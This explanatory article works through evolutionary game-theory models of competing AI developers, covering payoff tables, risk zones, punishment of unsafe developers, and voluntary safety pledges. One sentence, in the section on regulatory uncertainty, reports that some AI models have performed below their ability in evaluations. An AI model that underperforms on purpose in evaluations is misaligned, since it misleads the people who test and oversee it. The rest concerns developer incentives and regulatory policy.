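# Voluntary safety pledges among competing AI developers: evolutionary models and the real record

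## The AI race as an evolutionary game

A voluntary safety pledge is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to take precautions that the law doesn't require. Competition between developers makes these pledges hard to keep. Suppose two companies are working towards the same product, and the first to finish wins a prize much larger than anything either earns along the way. Safety work takes money and time, so a company that does it properly will probably lose to one that doesn't. Each company therefore has a reason to skip it, but if both do, both run the risk that the work would have reduced.

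If a government leaves this race alone, it risks the outcome described above. It could instead penalise every developer that cuts corners, but some shortcuts are nearly harmless, and a rule against all of them slows useful work. Regulators often can't tell which shortcuts are harmful, because the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then they are hard to control. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed letting developers promise safe conduct before the race starts and penalising only those who promise and then cut corners. Whether such promises can replace both inaction and a blanket rule depends largely on the conditions of the race before anyone makes a promise.

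### The race and its payoffs

The AI race model comes from *To Regulate or Not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020. It belongs to evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed to study how traits spread through animal populations. Social scientists now apply it to habits people copy from each other. In the model, companies imitate conduct that earns more, so they need not be perfectly rational, and one can calculate where the imitation leads.

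Two developers work through a series of rounds. In every round each of them chooses between SAFE, which means developing with safety precautions, and UNSAFE, which means developing without them. Six quantities settle the rest. The values here are the ones that recur in the authors' own examples:

- W = 100 is the number of rounds that a SAFE developer needs to finish.
- B = 10,000 is the prize for finishing first. Developers who finish together split it.
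- b = 4 is the income that the market yields in each round. The two developers divide it in proportion to their speed.
- c = 1 is what a SAFE developer pays for its precautions in each round.
- s = 1.5 is the speed of an UNSAFE developer, where a SAFE one moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer therefore finishes in W/s rounds, about 67.
- p_r is the disaster risk, the probability that a developer who always plays UNSAFE loses everything it has gained. It has no fixed value, and most of the results describe what happens as it rises from 0 to 1.

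A developer who plays UNSAFE in half the rounds runs half the disaster risk. The original paper also includes the probability that unsafe work is discovered in a given round and earns nothing. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) left this probability out of *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* because it is not needed to explain the results when the prize is this large. The pledge model uses this simpler version.

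Take a single round first. Each cell gives the income of the developer on the left.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | −c + b/2 = 1 | −c + b/(s+1) = 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | sb/(s+1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

UNSAFE earns more whatever the rival does, as betrayal does in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players who betray each other both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In this table, two UNSAFE developers earn 2 each and two SAFE developers earn only 1 each, because the UNSAFE pair doesn't pay for precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which used the same per-round payoffs with human players, also notes that mutual unsafe play carries no penalty within the round. Any dilemma therefore has to come from the disaster risk.

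The second table adds the risk and the prize. It shows the average payoff per round for developers who stick to one choice for the whole race.

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Always SAFE | B/2W + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Always UNSAFE | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 2.4) = 152.4(1 − p_r) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + 2) = 77(1 − p_r) |

Two SAFE developers finish together after 100 rounds and win 5,000 each, which is 50 a round, plus the 1 a round from the first table. A SAFE developer with an UNSAFE rival wins no prize and earns only 0.6 a round. The rival wins all 10,000 in two thirds of the time, which is 150 a round, plus 2.4. It keeps this only if disaster does not strike, so its total is multiplied by 1 − p_r. Two UNSAFE developers split the prize and earn 75 a round each, plus 2, and their totals are multiplied by the same factor.

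### How conduct spreads

Now imagine a population of Z = 100 developers who meet in pairs, race, and collect these payoffs. Every so often one developer compares itself with another at random and considers copying it. A developer who earns f_A takes over the conduct of one who earns f_B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

This expression is the Fermi function from statistical mechanics, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) adopted as a copying rule in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 0.5 whatever the payoffs, and as β grows, developers come to copy almost only those who earn more. With a disaster risk of 0.6, for instance, one UNSAFE developer in an otherwise SAFE population earns about 61 a round, while the others average 50.5. At β = 0.1, a SAFE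 developer that compares itself with the UNSAFE one copies it with probability 0.74.

If developers only copied one another, they would eventually all behave the same way, and nothing could change after that. The model therefore adds rare mutation, in which a developer occasionally picks a strategy at random. Mutations are so rare that each new strategy either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears, so at most two strategies exist at any time. The fixation probability is the chance that a new strategy spreads from one developer to all 100. If payoffs had no effect, this would be 1 in 100, because each developer would be equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone ends up with. The fixation probabilities are used to compute the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each uniform state over the very long run. The "frequency"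 of unsafe conduct reported in Han's papers is a share of this kind, not a count of companies.

Two strategies can be compared using a shortcut called risk dominance. SAFE is risk-dominant over UNSAFE when a lone SAFE newcomer is more likely to take over an UNSAFE population than a lone UNSAFE newcomer is to take over a SAFE one. In a large population, this is true when SAFE's two payoffs in the table (against SAFE and against UNSAFE) add up to more than UNSAFE's two. The risk-dominant strategy therefore has the higher average payoff for a developer who considers its rival equally likely to choose either one. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) showed that, under the Fermi rule, this test works at any intensity of selection.

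### Three zones

Two comparisons now sort races by their disaster risk. One concerns what developers earn as a group. Two SAFE developers do better than two UNSAFE ones when

51 > 77(1 − p_r)

that is, when the disaster risk exceeds 0.34. If one leaves out the small per-round incomes, only the prize terms remain, B/2W > (1 − p_r)sB/2W, and the boundary is 1 − 1/s, or 0.33.

The other comparison is the test for risk dominance, which gives the conduct that tends to take over. SAFE passes it when

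51 + 0.6 > (152.4 + 77)(1 − p_r)

which needs a disaster risk above 0.775. The same simplification turns this into 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. The 3 is a count of half-prizes. An UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize from a SAFE rival and half of it from an UNSAFE one, three halves altogether, where a SAFE developer gets one half from a SAFE rival and nothing from an UNSAFE one.

Han and colleagues call disaster risks below 0.33 the innovation zone. At a risk of 0.2, two UNSAFE developers average 61.6 each, more than the 51 of a SAFE pair. Unsafe conduct also spreads, so imitation leads the population to the outcome where developers earn most. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safe conduct earns the group more and spreads without intervention; at a risk of 0.9, even an UNSAFE developer with a SAFE rival gets only 15.2. The dilemma zone lies between the two. At 0.6, two UNSAFE developers earn 30.8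 each, less than the 51 they would earn if both were SAFE, but unsafe conduct still takes over because a developer who defects from a SAFE population earns 61. Han and colleagues conclude that restraining unsafe development raises the developers' total payoff only in this middle zone. In the innovation zone it lowers the total, which is what over-regulation means in these models, and penalizing every unsafe developer has this effect.

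The switch at the upper boundary is abrupt. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, a population at a disaster risk of 0.77 spends about 9,000 times as long in the UNSAFE state as in the SAFE one. At a risk of 0.79, SAFE predominates by an even larger factor. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI project to two decimal places, so the model can't usefully predict the outcome of a particular race near the boundary.

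The dilemma zone also contains two different problems, as the payoffs in the second table show. Up to a risk of about 0.67, UNSAFE is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely, so a promise needs a penalty for breaking it. Above that risk, each developer does best by matching its rival's choice, so the problem is one of trust, and a promise that the rival believes could be enough to solve it.

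The trust problem persists above a risk of 0.78, because UNSAFE remains the best reply to UNSAFE up to a risk of 0.99, well inside the compliance zone. At a risk of 0.9, a population that starts out UNSAFE needs about 17 SAFE developers in every 100 before SAFE becomes the better choice. From that start, SAFE spreads unaided only in the very long run, when chance eventually produces those 17, so an industry where unsafe practice is already the norm could wait a long time.

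Han and colleagues included a developer that starts out cooperative and then copies its rival's last move. This strategy often does well in repeated games, but adding it moved neither boundary. After one round the UNSAFE rival is half a step ahead. The conditional developer then matches its speed but never closes the gap, so it loses the whole prize. With more developers in the same race, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone shrinks.

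### What the payoffs count

The "group" in these comparisons consists of the developers. The payoffs leave out people who would suffer from an AI disaster without having a stake in the race. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of the rival's payoff, and in a short race the boundaries did not move. That result is weak reassurance, because the SAFE rival of an UNSAFE winner has only 0.6 to lose. In the innovation zone, skipping precautions gives developers the highest payoff, but for a technology that could do wide damage, it may well not be best for anyone else.

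Most of the innovation zone's size comes from another choice, counting payoffs per round. Two UNSAFE developers who escape disaster win 5,000 each, the same as two SAFE developers, but sooner. Counting per round makes the faster win worth half as much again, which is sensible if a developer who finishes one race goes straight into another like it. For a race that happens only once, total payoffs are the more natural measure. A SAFE pair then earns 5,100 each and an UNSAFE pair about 5,133(1 − p_r) each, so safety is better for the group at any disaster risk above two thirds of one per cent. The innovation zone almost disappears, and the dilemma zone extends from that threshold to a disaster risk of about 0.66.

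The same accounting produces odd results when shortcuts save a lot of time. If skipping safety tripled a developer's speed, the lower boundary would rise to 0.67, and unsafe development would count as the preferred outcome even in a race where each participant had a 60 per cent chance of ruin. The mathematics is correct, but the case against blanket penalties depends on the innovation zone, so it is stronger for a stream of ordinary products, where speed compounds, than for a single race to a decisive system.

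### Short races and long ones

Both boundaries hold only in a short race, where the prize divided by the number of rounds (B/W, here 100) is much larger than the income from each round (b, here 4). The models of penalties and pledges that build on this one make the same assumption.

In a long race, with W at a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round. Neither the prize nor speed then matters much to the developers' joint payoff, which depends on market income, the cost of precautions and the chance of getting caught. Reciprocity works again because losing the first round no longer decides the outcome. If nobody ever catches unsafe developers, the conditional strategy becomes risk-dominant over UNSAFE from a disaster risk of 0.25, although UNSAFE would pay the group better up to 0.5. Between those values, developers are more careful than their joint interest requires, and Han and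 colleagues suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking there.

Which description fits AI is debatable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, criticises existing work for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, and mentions joint safety testing and profit-sharing as arrangements under which development need not be winner-takes-all. A company that already earns well from each version of its product, and expects to keep doing so after a rival gets ahead, probably falls between the two cases.

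### A handful of firms

The model assumes a population of 100 developers that imitate one another, but Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the commercial AI race as one among a handful of companies, and these companies have strategy departments. Economists would sooner model them as firms that anticipate each other, as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) do in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. One can reply that there are hundreds of AI races with different goals, as in The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, or that the imitators are individual researchers, which is how LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) read a similar model in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. Neither reply fits the few firms at the frontier well. The objection weakens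 risk dominance less than it weakens the assumption of copying. Traulsen and Hauert give an exact version of the test for small populations, in which a developer's payoff against its own kind gets the weight Z − 2 and its payoff against the other kind the weight Z. With the payoffs above, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 in a large population to 0.84 with five developers and 0.90 with three, so the large-population figure understates how easily unsafe conduct takes hold among a few rivals. The coin-toss reading still applies to two calculating firms that copy nobody. Where matching the rival is the best reply either way, it picks out the choice that loses less if the firm guesses wrong about its rival. It doesn't show how quickly firms would settle on that choice, or what happens if they talk to each other first.

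## Punishing every unsafe developer

In the dilemma zone, developers copy unsafe conduct because it earns more, but they all end up earning less than if they had stayed safe. To study what happens when safe developers can retaliate, Han and colleagues added a third kind of developer to the race, a punisher, who always plays SAFE and slows down any rival that plays UNSAFE. Developers make no pledges in this version, so punishers target everyone who skips precautions. The same researchers later used this unconditional punishment as the benchmark for judging pledges.

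### What it means to slow a rival down

The penalty reduces the rival's speed by s_β and the punisher's own speed by s_α. From the round after the first violation, the rival therefore moves at a speed of 1.5 − s_β and the punisher at 1 − s_α. A negative speed means that the penalty destroys work already done. The penalty stays the same however often the rival offends.

In practice, a company might report a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share knowledge and collaborate with it. Han and colleagues give these examples but don't estimate how much either would slow the two companies. A complaint takes some legal work and could tie the rival up in an investigation for months, so s_α would probably be small next to s_β. A refusal to collaborate deprives both companies of each other's knowledge, so the two losses would probably be closer. Companies can also slow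 a rival for selfish reasons, for example with a cyber-attack. The model excludes this by assuming that punishers always recognise unsafe conduct and act only against it.

The penalty targets speed because little else matters in a short race, where the prize is much larger than the income from each round. For the same reason, a fine set as a share of current revenue would hardly deter anyone, unless it was large enough to threaten a developer's chance of winning the prize.

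### Penalties that cost both sides the same

The table compares four penalties in the race from the previous section, where a SAFE developer needs 100 rounds. The last column gives the disaster risk above which the punisher is risk-dominant over the unsafe developer.

| s_α | s_β | Punisher's speed | Rival's speed | Who finishes first | Punisher risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Rival, after 67 rounds | 0.78 |
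| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Rival, after 198 rounds | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Nobody | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Punisher, after 142 rounds | Any risk |

When s_α equals s_β and both are below 1.5, the unsafe developer still wins the race, but it needs more rounds. Call that number r. Leaving out the small per-round incomes, the punisher is risk-dominant when

(1 − p_r)(sB/2W + B/r) < B/2W

On the left are the unsafe developer's winnings per round against its own kind and against a punisher. On the right are a punisher's winnings against another punisher; against an unsafe developer it wins nothing. Solving for the risk gives

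p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

so the boundary falls as r rises. Penalties of 1 on each side stop the punisher dead and leave the rival crawling, which moves the boundary from 0.78 to 0.60. Penalties of 1.5 stop both developers for good. The boundary then drops to 0.33, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

Punishment can therefore help even when it ruins the punisher's own chances in the race. Han and colleagues contrast this with standard games about cooperation, where punishment works only if the punisher loses much less than the target. But the result for penalties below 1.5 depends on averaging payoffs per round, so a prize won after 198 rounds counts for about a third as much as one won after 67. In a race that happens only once, the unsafe developer gets the same prize however long it takes, so only a penalty that stopped it completely would deter it.

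Punishers can also disappear once everyone is safe. They then have nobody to punish and earn exactly what ordinary SAFE developers earn, so chance can replace them with developers who never punish, among whom unsafe conduct can spread. In the part of the dilemma zone where punishers have the advantage, the population therefore cycles from unsafe developers to punishers, then to safe developers who don't punish, and back to unsafe ones. Punishment makes unsafe conduct rarer there but doesn't eliminate it.

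### Penalties that are cheap to give and heavy to receive

The last row of the table is different because the punisher wins. With s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, it moves at 0.7 and its rival at 0.5. The rival gained half a step in the first round, before the penalty began, and loses that lead within three rounds. The punisher finishes after about 142 rounds, when the rival still has more than a quarter of the way to go. In general, the punisher wins if it is still moving and

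s_β − s_α > s − 1

Give or take the half-step lead, the rival has to lose more speed than the punisher, by a margin larger than the advantage the rival gained from skipping precautions, which is 0.5 here.

Disaster risk doesn't affect this condition. In the model, a disaster wipes out an unsafe developer's gains only if that developer wins or ties. Here the unsafe developer loses, so the payoffs are the same at a risk of 0.9 as at zero, about 71.5 a round for the punisher and 1.7 for the rival. The punisher earns more than the 51 it would get against a safe rival because it takes the whole prize instead of splitting it.

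In the dilemma zone, this benefits the group. At a disaster risk of 0.6, developers in an unsafe population average 30.8. A single punisher among them earns 71.5, the others copy it, and they all end up with 51. The less efficient penalty, with s_α = s_β = 1, does much worse; in their paper on pledges, Han and colleagues found that it left unsafe conduct common across a large part of the zone.

In the compliance zone, safe conduct prevails in the long run with or without punishment, but punishment could make it spread sooner. At a risk of 0.9, a single punisher in an unsafe industry would earn 71.5 while the developers around it averaged 7.7, so safe conduct could spread without chance first producing a group of safe developers.

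In the innovation zone, punishing every unsafe developer ends up lowering everyone's income. At a risk of 0.2, unsafe developers average 61.6 a round. A punisher who appears among them earns 71.5, so the others copy it. Once all of them are punishers, there are no unsafe rivals left to beat, and everyone earns 51, which is 17 per cent less than when they were all unsafe. This is the over-regulation that Han and colleagues warn about.

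With these penalties, a lone punisher earns more than the unsafe developers around it once the disaster risk reaches about 0.07. This fits the pledge paper's finding that over-regulation covers much, but not all, of the innovation zone. The figure of 71.5 also raises a doubt about leaving enforcement to competitors. A company that earns more by slowing a rival than by racing it fairly has a reason to accuse safe rivals too, and the model simply assumes that punishers don't do this.

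Having a regulator punish unsafe developers removes that temptation but still leads to over-regulation. Han and colleagues tested an outside institution that slows every unsafe developer without slowing anyone else. With a penalty of s_β = 1, it suppressed unsafe conduct in the innovation zone as well. Halving the penalty to 0.5 reduced this effect but also made the regulator less effective in the dilemma zone.

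### Why a regulator can't punish only in the right zone

Regulators could limit penalties to unsafe developers whose projects have a disaster risk above 0.33, but that boundary depends on how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions. If skipping them doubled developers' speed, the innovation zone would reach up to 0.5, and a project with a disaster risk of 0.4 would move from the dilemma zone into the innovation zone. A regulator would have to know both how dangerous the work is and how much time the precautions take. Developers are the best source on the time needed, but they have a reason to exaggerate it, because the case for not penalising them is stronger when precautions seem slower.

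Han and colleagues link this problem to a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because industries and habits have grown up around the technology. Collingridge thought competition made this worse, since rivals all trying to perfect the same design stop looking for alternatives. A regulator who waits to see which zone a race is in may therefore find out too late to act.

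*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early rules may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Developers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, which is roughly what an estimate of p_r would require. Tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use, and some models have performed below their ability in evaluations. Much of the existing evidence stays inside the companies. Capabilities also improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

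Some governments already try to sort projects by risk, which they estimate from the computing power used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues note that this measure may be becoming less useful, because developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. A rule based on training compute can therefore class a dangerous project as low-risk even when its developer complies.

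*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience has refuted the extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma. Regulators have limited pollution from new products because the pollutants were familiar. Civil aviation became very safe because engineers built in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations learned from each failure. The article also counts nuclear power as a success, though Collingridge regarded it as a prime example of his dilemma. The article finds control hardest where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, and general-purpose AI is closer to that description than to aviation. But there are few leading AI developers, which makes them easier for regulators to watch.

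Collingridge recommended dealing with ignorance by keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, likewise argues that Collingridge never thought the dilemma impossible to overcome, and favours early rules that change as evidence comes in. This advice suits a technology that develops slowly better than a short race, because a regulator may get no second attempt if the first developer to finish takes everything.

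Blanket punishment can still be worthwhile when a regulator can't tell which races are in the dilemma zone. Suppose punishment makes everyone safe wherever it applies, and the regulator thinks every disaster risk from 0 to 0.78 is equally likely. Developers average about 47 a round if it punishes nobody and 51 if it punishes everybody. If it knew the risk in each race, it could punish only in the dilemma zone, and the average would be about 57. More generally, punishing everybody beats punishing nobody whenever the average risk of the races below 0.78 is higher than 0.34. An uncertain regulator therefore has reason to reject blanket penalties only if it believes most races are fairly harmless or has a way to get closer to 57 without measuring the risk.

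Han and colleagues also tested rewards, in which safe developers gave up some speed to help safe partners go faster. These rewards did not reduce unsafe development in the innovation zone. In the dilemma zone, they were often less effective than punishment, and did better only when helping slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient considerably more. The researchers therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown, and strong penalties for technologies known to be dangerous from the start, such as new aircraft and medical products.

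## Letting developers pledge before they race

To apply penalties only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would have to find out how risky each race is. The pledge model that Han and colleagues published in *Technology in Society* in 2022 doesn't need this information, because developers decide whether penalties apply to them.

The idea comes from models of cooperation, in which promises made before the game had already helped players work together. The best conduct for the group is clear from the start in those games, but in the AI race it depends on the zone. Pledges therefore have to encourage safe conduct in the dilemma zone without discouraging unsafe conduct in the innovation zone.

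### From the offer to the penalty

Every race now goes through four steps:

1. Before the race, each developer either promises to play SAFE in every round or declines.
2. The pledge takes effect only if both promise. If either declines, neither can penalise the other, whatever they do.
3. They race under the same rules as before, and each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE in every round.
4. If the pledge is in effect and one of them plays UNSAFE, the other can slow it down from the next round on. The violator loses speed s_β and the punisher loses s_α, as with unconditional punishment.

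Pledging also lowers a developer's payoff by ε each round, because a developer that commits itself gives up other options. The paper gives no value for ε, and most of the calculations below leave it out. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which an outside institution imposes the penalty.

The paper distinguishes this arrangement from soft law, such as codes of conduct and professional guidelines, which governments can't enforce directly. Developers can choose whether to join the pledge, but once it takes effect, it binds those who joined, much like a contract. The paper suggests that ordinary legal contracts could enforce it.

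### Five kinds of developer

Each developer sticks to one of five strategies:

- A punishing pledger (PS in the paper) pledges, keeps its word and penalises a partner who doesn't. If the rival declines to pledge, it plays UNSAFE.
- A non-punishing pledger (AS-in) does the same but never penalises anyone, which saves it the cost of doing so.
- A false pledger (AU-in) pledges and then plays UNSAFE.
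- An unpledged safe developer (AS-out) declines to pledge and plays SAFE anyway.
- An open risk-taker (AU-out) declines to pledge and plays UNSAFE. Han and colleagues call this "honest" unsafe behaviour.

They left out some other possibilities, such as a false pledger that penalises other false pledgers, because it would earn less than one that doesn't.

The table shows what the developer on the left does when it meets each of the others.

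| | Punishing pledger | Non-punishing pledger | False pledger | Unpledged safe | Open risk-taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE, and penalises | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Non-punishing pledger | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| False pledger | UNSAFE, and loses speed | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Unpledged safe | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE |
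| Open risk-taker | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |

The next table shows the income per round from this conduct, for a disaster risk of 0.6 and the penalty from the previous section (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1). It leaves out ε.

| | Punishing pledger | Non-punishing pledger | False pledger | Unpledged safe | Open risk-taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | 51 | 51 | 71.5 | 61 | 30.8 |
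| Non-punishing pledger | 51 | 51 | 0.6 | 61 | 30.8 |
| False pledger | 1.7 | 61 | 30.8 | 61 | 30.8 |
| Unpledged safe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 |
| Open risk-taker | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 61 | 30.8 |

Without pledges, an unsafe developer could earn 61 against any safe rival that didn't punish it. With pledges, an open risk-taker can earn that much only against safe developers that don't pledge. All other developers also play UNSAFE when the risk-taker declines to pledge, so it earns 30.8 against them.

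### Why pledging spreads only where safety pays

A punishing pledger earns 51 − ε with another pledger and 77(1 − p_r) with an open risk-taker. The open risk-taker earns 77(1 − p_r) with either. Pledging is therefore risk-dominant over open risk-taking when

(51 − ε) + 77(1 − p_r) > 77(1 − p_r) + 77(1 − p_r)

When these two developers meet, both play UNSAFE and earn the same, so that payoff appears on both sides and cancels out. This leaves

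51 − ε > 77(1 − p_r)

Apart from ε, this is the test of whether two SAFE developers earn more than two UNSAFE ones. If ε is negligible, it is met above a disaster risk of about 0.34, where the dilemma zone begins. (The formula assumes that a pledger pays ε only when the pledge takes effect. If it also pays when a rival declines, ε counts twice.)

Without pledges, the disaster risk must be almost 0.78 for a SAFE developer to pass the same test, even if it copies its rival's last move after the first round, because it reacts too late. The pledger also matches its rival's conduct, but it learns before the race whether the rival will pledge, so it doesn't start at a disadvantage.

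Above the threshold, a developer choosing between these two strategies can't lose by pledging. If the rival also pledges and keeps its word, both earn more, and if the rival declines, the pledger earns as much as it would have by openly taking risks. The result therefore depends less on imitation than most others in these models, since a company that calculated its best choice would also pledge. It also doesn't depend on the number of developers. In Traulsen and Hauert's exact test for small populations, the two equal payoffs have the same weight and cancel, so the threshold remains at 0.34 with three developers, compared with 0.90 for safety without a pledge.

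Pledges also make it easier for an unsafe industry to change. Without pledges, at a disaster risk of 0.9, about 17 developers in 100 had to be SAFE before SAFE became the better choice. A lone pledger among open risk-takers earns the same as they do, and two pledgers earn more when they meet. With 100 developers, a disaster risk of 0.6 and β = 1, pledging spreads from a single developer to all the others with a probability of about 0.26, compared with 0.01 if payoffs had no effect.

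In the innovation zone, two developers that openly take risks earn more than two pledgers, so pledging dies out. A lone unconditional punisher could still take over there by slowing its unsafe rivals. A pledger can't slow a rival that never pledged, so over-regulation doesn't arise.

All of this can happen without anyone measuring the disaster risk. If skipping precautions saved more time, the innovation zone would grow, and the pledge threshold would rise with the zone's boundary. Therefore, if making a pledge did not itself reduce a developer's payoff, developers would average about 57 a round, as they would under a regulator that knew the risk in each race.

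Developers don't have to estimate the risk, but their earnings have to reflect it. In the model, they compare average payoffs, which already include losses from disasters. In practice, they would instead see how particular companies had done so far. At a disaster risk of 0.6, two open risk-takers average 30.8 each, but a pair that had escaped disaster would have earned 77 each. Anyone who copied the survivors would give up pledging, whatever the level of risk. This problem is less serious for frequent, limited failures than for a disaster that has never happened.

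The threshold also depends on how developers compare results. If they compare total payoffs instead of payoffs per round, pledging spreads once the disaster risk reaches about 0.67 per cent. Under either comparison, whether pledging spreads depends only on the developers' own interests. At a disaster risk of 30 per cent, for example, developers who compare payoffs per round have no reason to pledge and remain free to take the risk, even if most of the harm would fall on the public.

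### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers with all five strategies available. Open risk-takers prevailed in the innovation zone, and punishing pledgers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, as expected from the threshold. They report that unpledged safe developers prevailed in the rest of the dilemma zone and in the compliance zone. Unsafe conduct was therefore common where it benefited developers most as a group and rare elsewhere.

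They compared this with a population in which punishers slow every unsafe developer, treating it as a case where a safety agreement binds everyone without their having chosen it. When punishing slowed the punisher much less than the developer punished (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1), unconditional punishment suppressed unsafe conduct in much of the innovation zone, but pledges didn't. In the dilemma zone, pledges with this penalty kept developers safe nearly all the time. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the payoffs imply that the population consists of punishing pledgers about 98 per cent of the time if ε is negligible. Chance sometimes replaces them with non-punishing pledgers, whom false pledgers exploit until punishers take over again.

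When the penalty harmed both sides equally (s_α = s_β = 1), pledges reduced the unsafe conduct that unconditional punishment left in the dilemma zone, though some false pledgers remained. With this penalty, an unconditional punisher is risk-dominant only when the disaster risk is above 0.60, while a pledger is risk-dominant from 0.34. A pledger doesn't need to penalise an open risk-taker, because playing UNSAFE itself is enough to stop the rival from gaining by refusing to pledge. The penalty's severity therefore matters only for dealing with false pledgers.

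Han and colleagues also varied s_α and s_β. At a disaster risk of 0.6, pledges led to less unsafe conduct than unconditional punishment for most combinations of the two. At 0.75 and 0.9, safe conduct prevailed under both systems. The results were similar when developers responded a tenth as strongly or ten times as strongly to differences in payoff (β = 0.1 and β = 10). Even at β = 0.1, small differences in payoff add up in a population of 100. At a disaster risk of 0.36, just above the threshold, one pledger is over 4,000 times as likely to take over a population of open risk-takers as one open risk-taker is to take over a population of pledgers.

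In most of these simulations, skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast. In *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short summary of this work, Han, Santos and colleagues compared outcomes across a range of speeds and disaster risks and found the same advantage for pledges in the innovation zone.

### Who prevails when the risk is high

The finding that unpledged safe developers prevail at high risk doesn't fit the payoffs in the paper. When one of them meets a pledger, the pledge can't take effect, so the pledger plays UNSAFE and wins the whole prize unless disaster strikes. A pledger is therefore risk-dominant when

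(51 − ε) + 152.4(1 − p_r) > 51 + 0.6

If ε is small, this is true up to a disaster risk of about 0.99. Pledgers should therefore replace unpledged safe developers in the upper part of the dilemma zone and in most of the compliance zone. Punishing and non-punishing pledgers should be about equally common there, because false pledgers no longer gain by exploiting those who don't punish once the disaster risk is above 0.67.

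The paper's appendix reports almost exactly this outcome, but for a variant of the model in which, according to the captions, "AU-in" always plays SAFE. That must be a slip for AS-in, the non-punishing pledger, since false pledgers play UNSAFE by definition. In this variant, non-punishing pledgers and unpledged safe developers treat each other equally well, but only the pledgers ever lose ε. Unpledged safe developers can therefore replace the pledgers, and are also protected against occasional unsafe newcomers when the disaster risk is above about 0.67. The paper reports this pattern for the main model, so the two sets of results seem to have been swapped.

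The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion about safety, because a population entirely of either kind plays SAFE in every round. It does affect costs, because pledgers would keep paying ε in races where developers would mostly be safe without an agreement.

A mixed population is less safe. If half the developers pledge and the other half are safe without pledging, about half of all races pair a pledger with a non-pledger. In each of those races, the pledger plays UNSAFE even though its rival always plays SAFE. At a disaster risk of 0.9, the pledger earns 15.2 this way, compared with the 51 it would have earned by staying SAFE. Developers in the model don't check what a rival is doing before giving up their own precautions, as a sensible company probably would.

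### What happens if pledgers stay safe

Pledging spreads in the lower part of the dilemma zone only because pledgers play UNSAFE when a rival declines to pledge. If they all stayed SAFE instead, an open risk-taker would gain as much from them as from safe developers who never pledge. Pledging would then again spread only if the disaster risk reached about 0.78, even with no setup cost. A penalty can't prevent this because the open risk-taker hasn't broken a promise.

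Han and colleagues say in a footnote that they also considered a version in which these developers play SAFE whether or not there is an agreement, and that it led to similar levels of safety. This appears to be the variant in the appendix. In a caption there, they still attribute the defeat of open risk-takers to punishing pledgers playing UNSAFE when there is no agreement. The variant therefore seems to change only the non-punishing pledgers and doesn't test what would happen if every pledger stayed SAFE.

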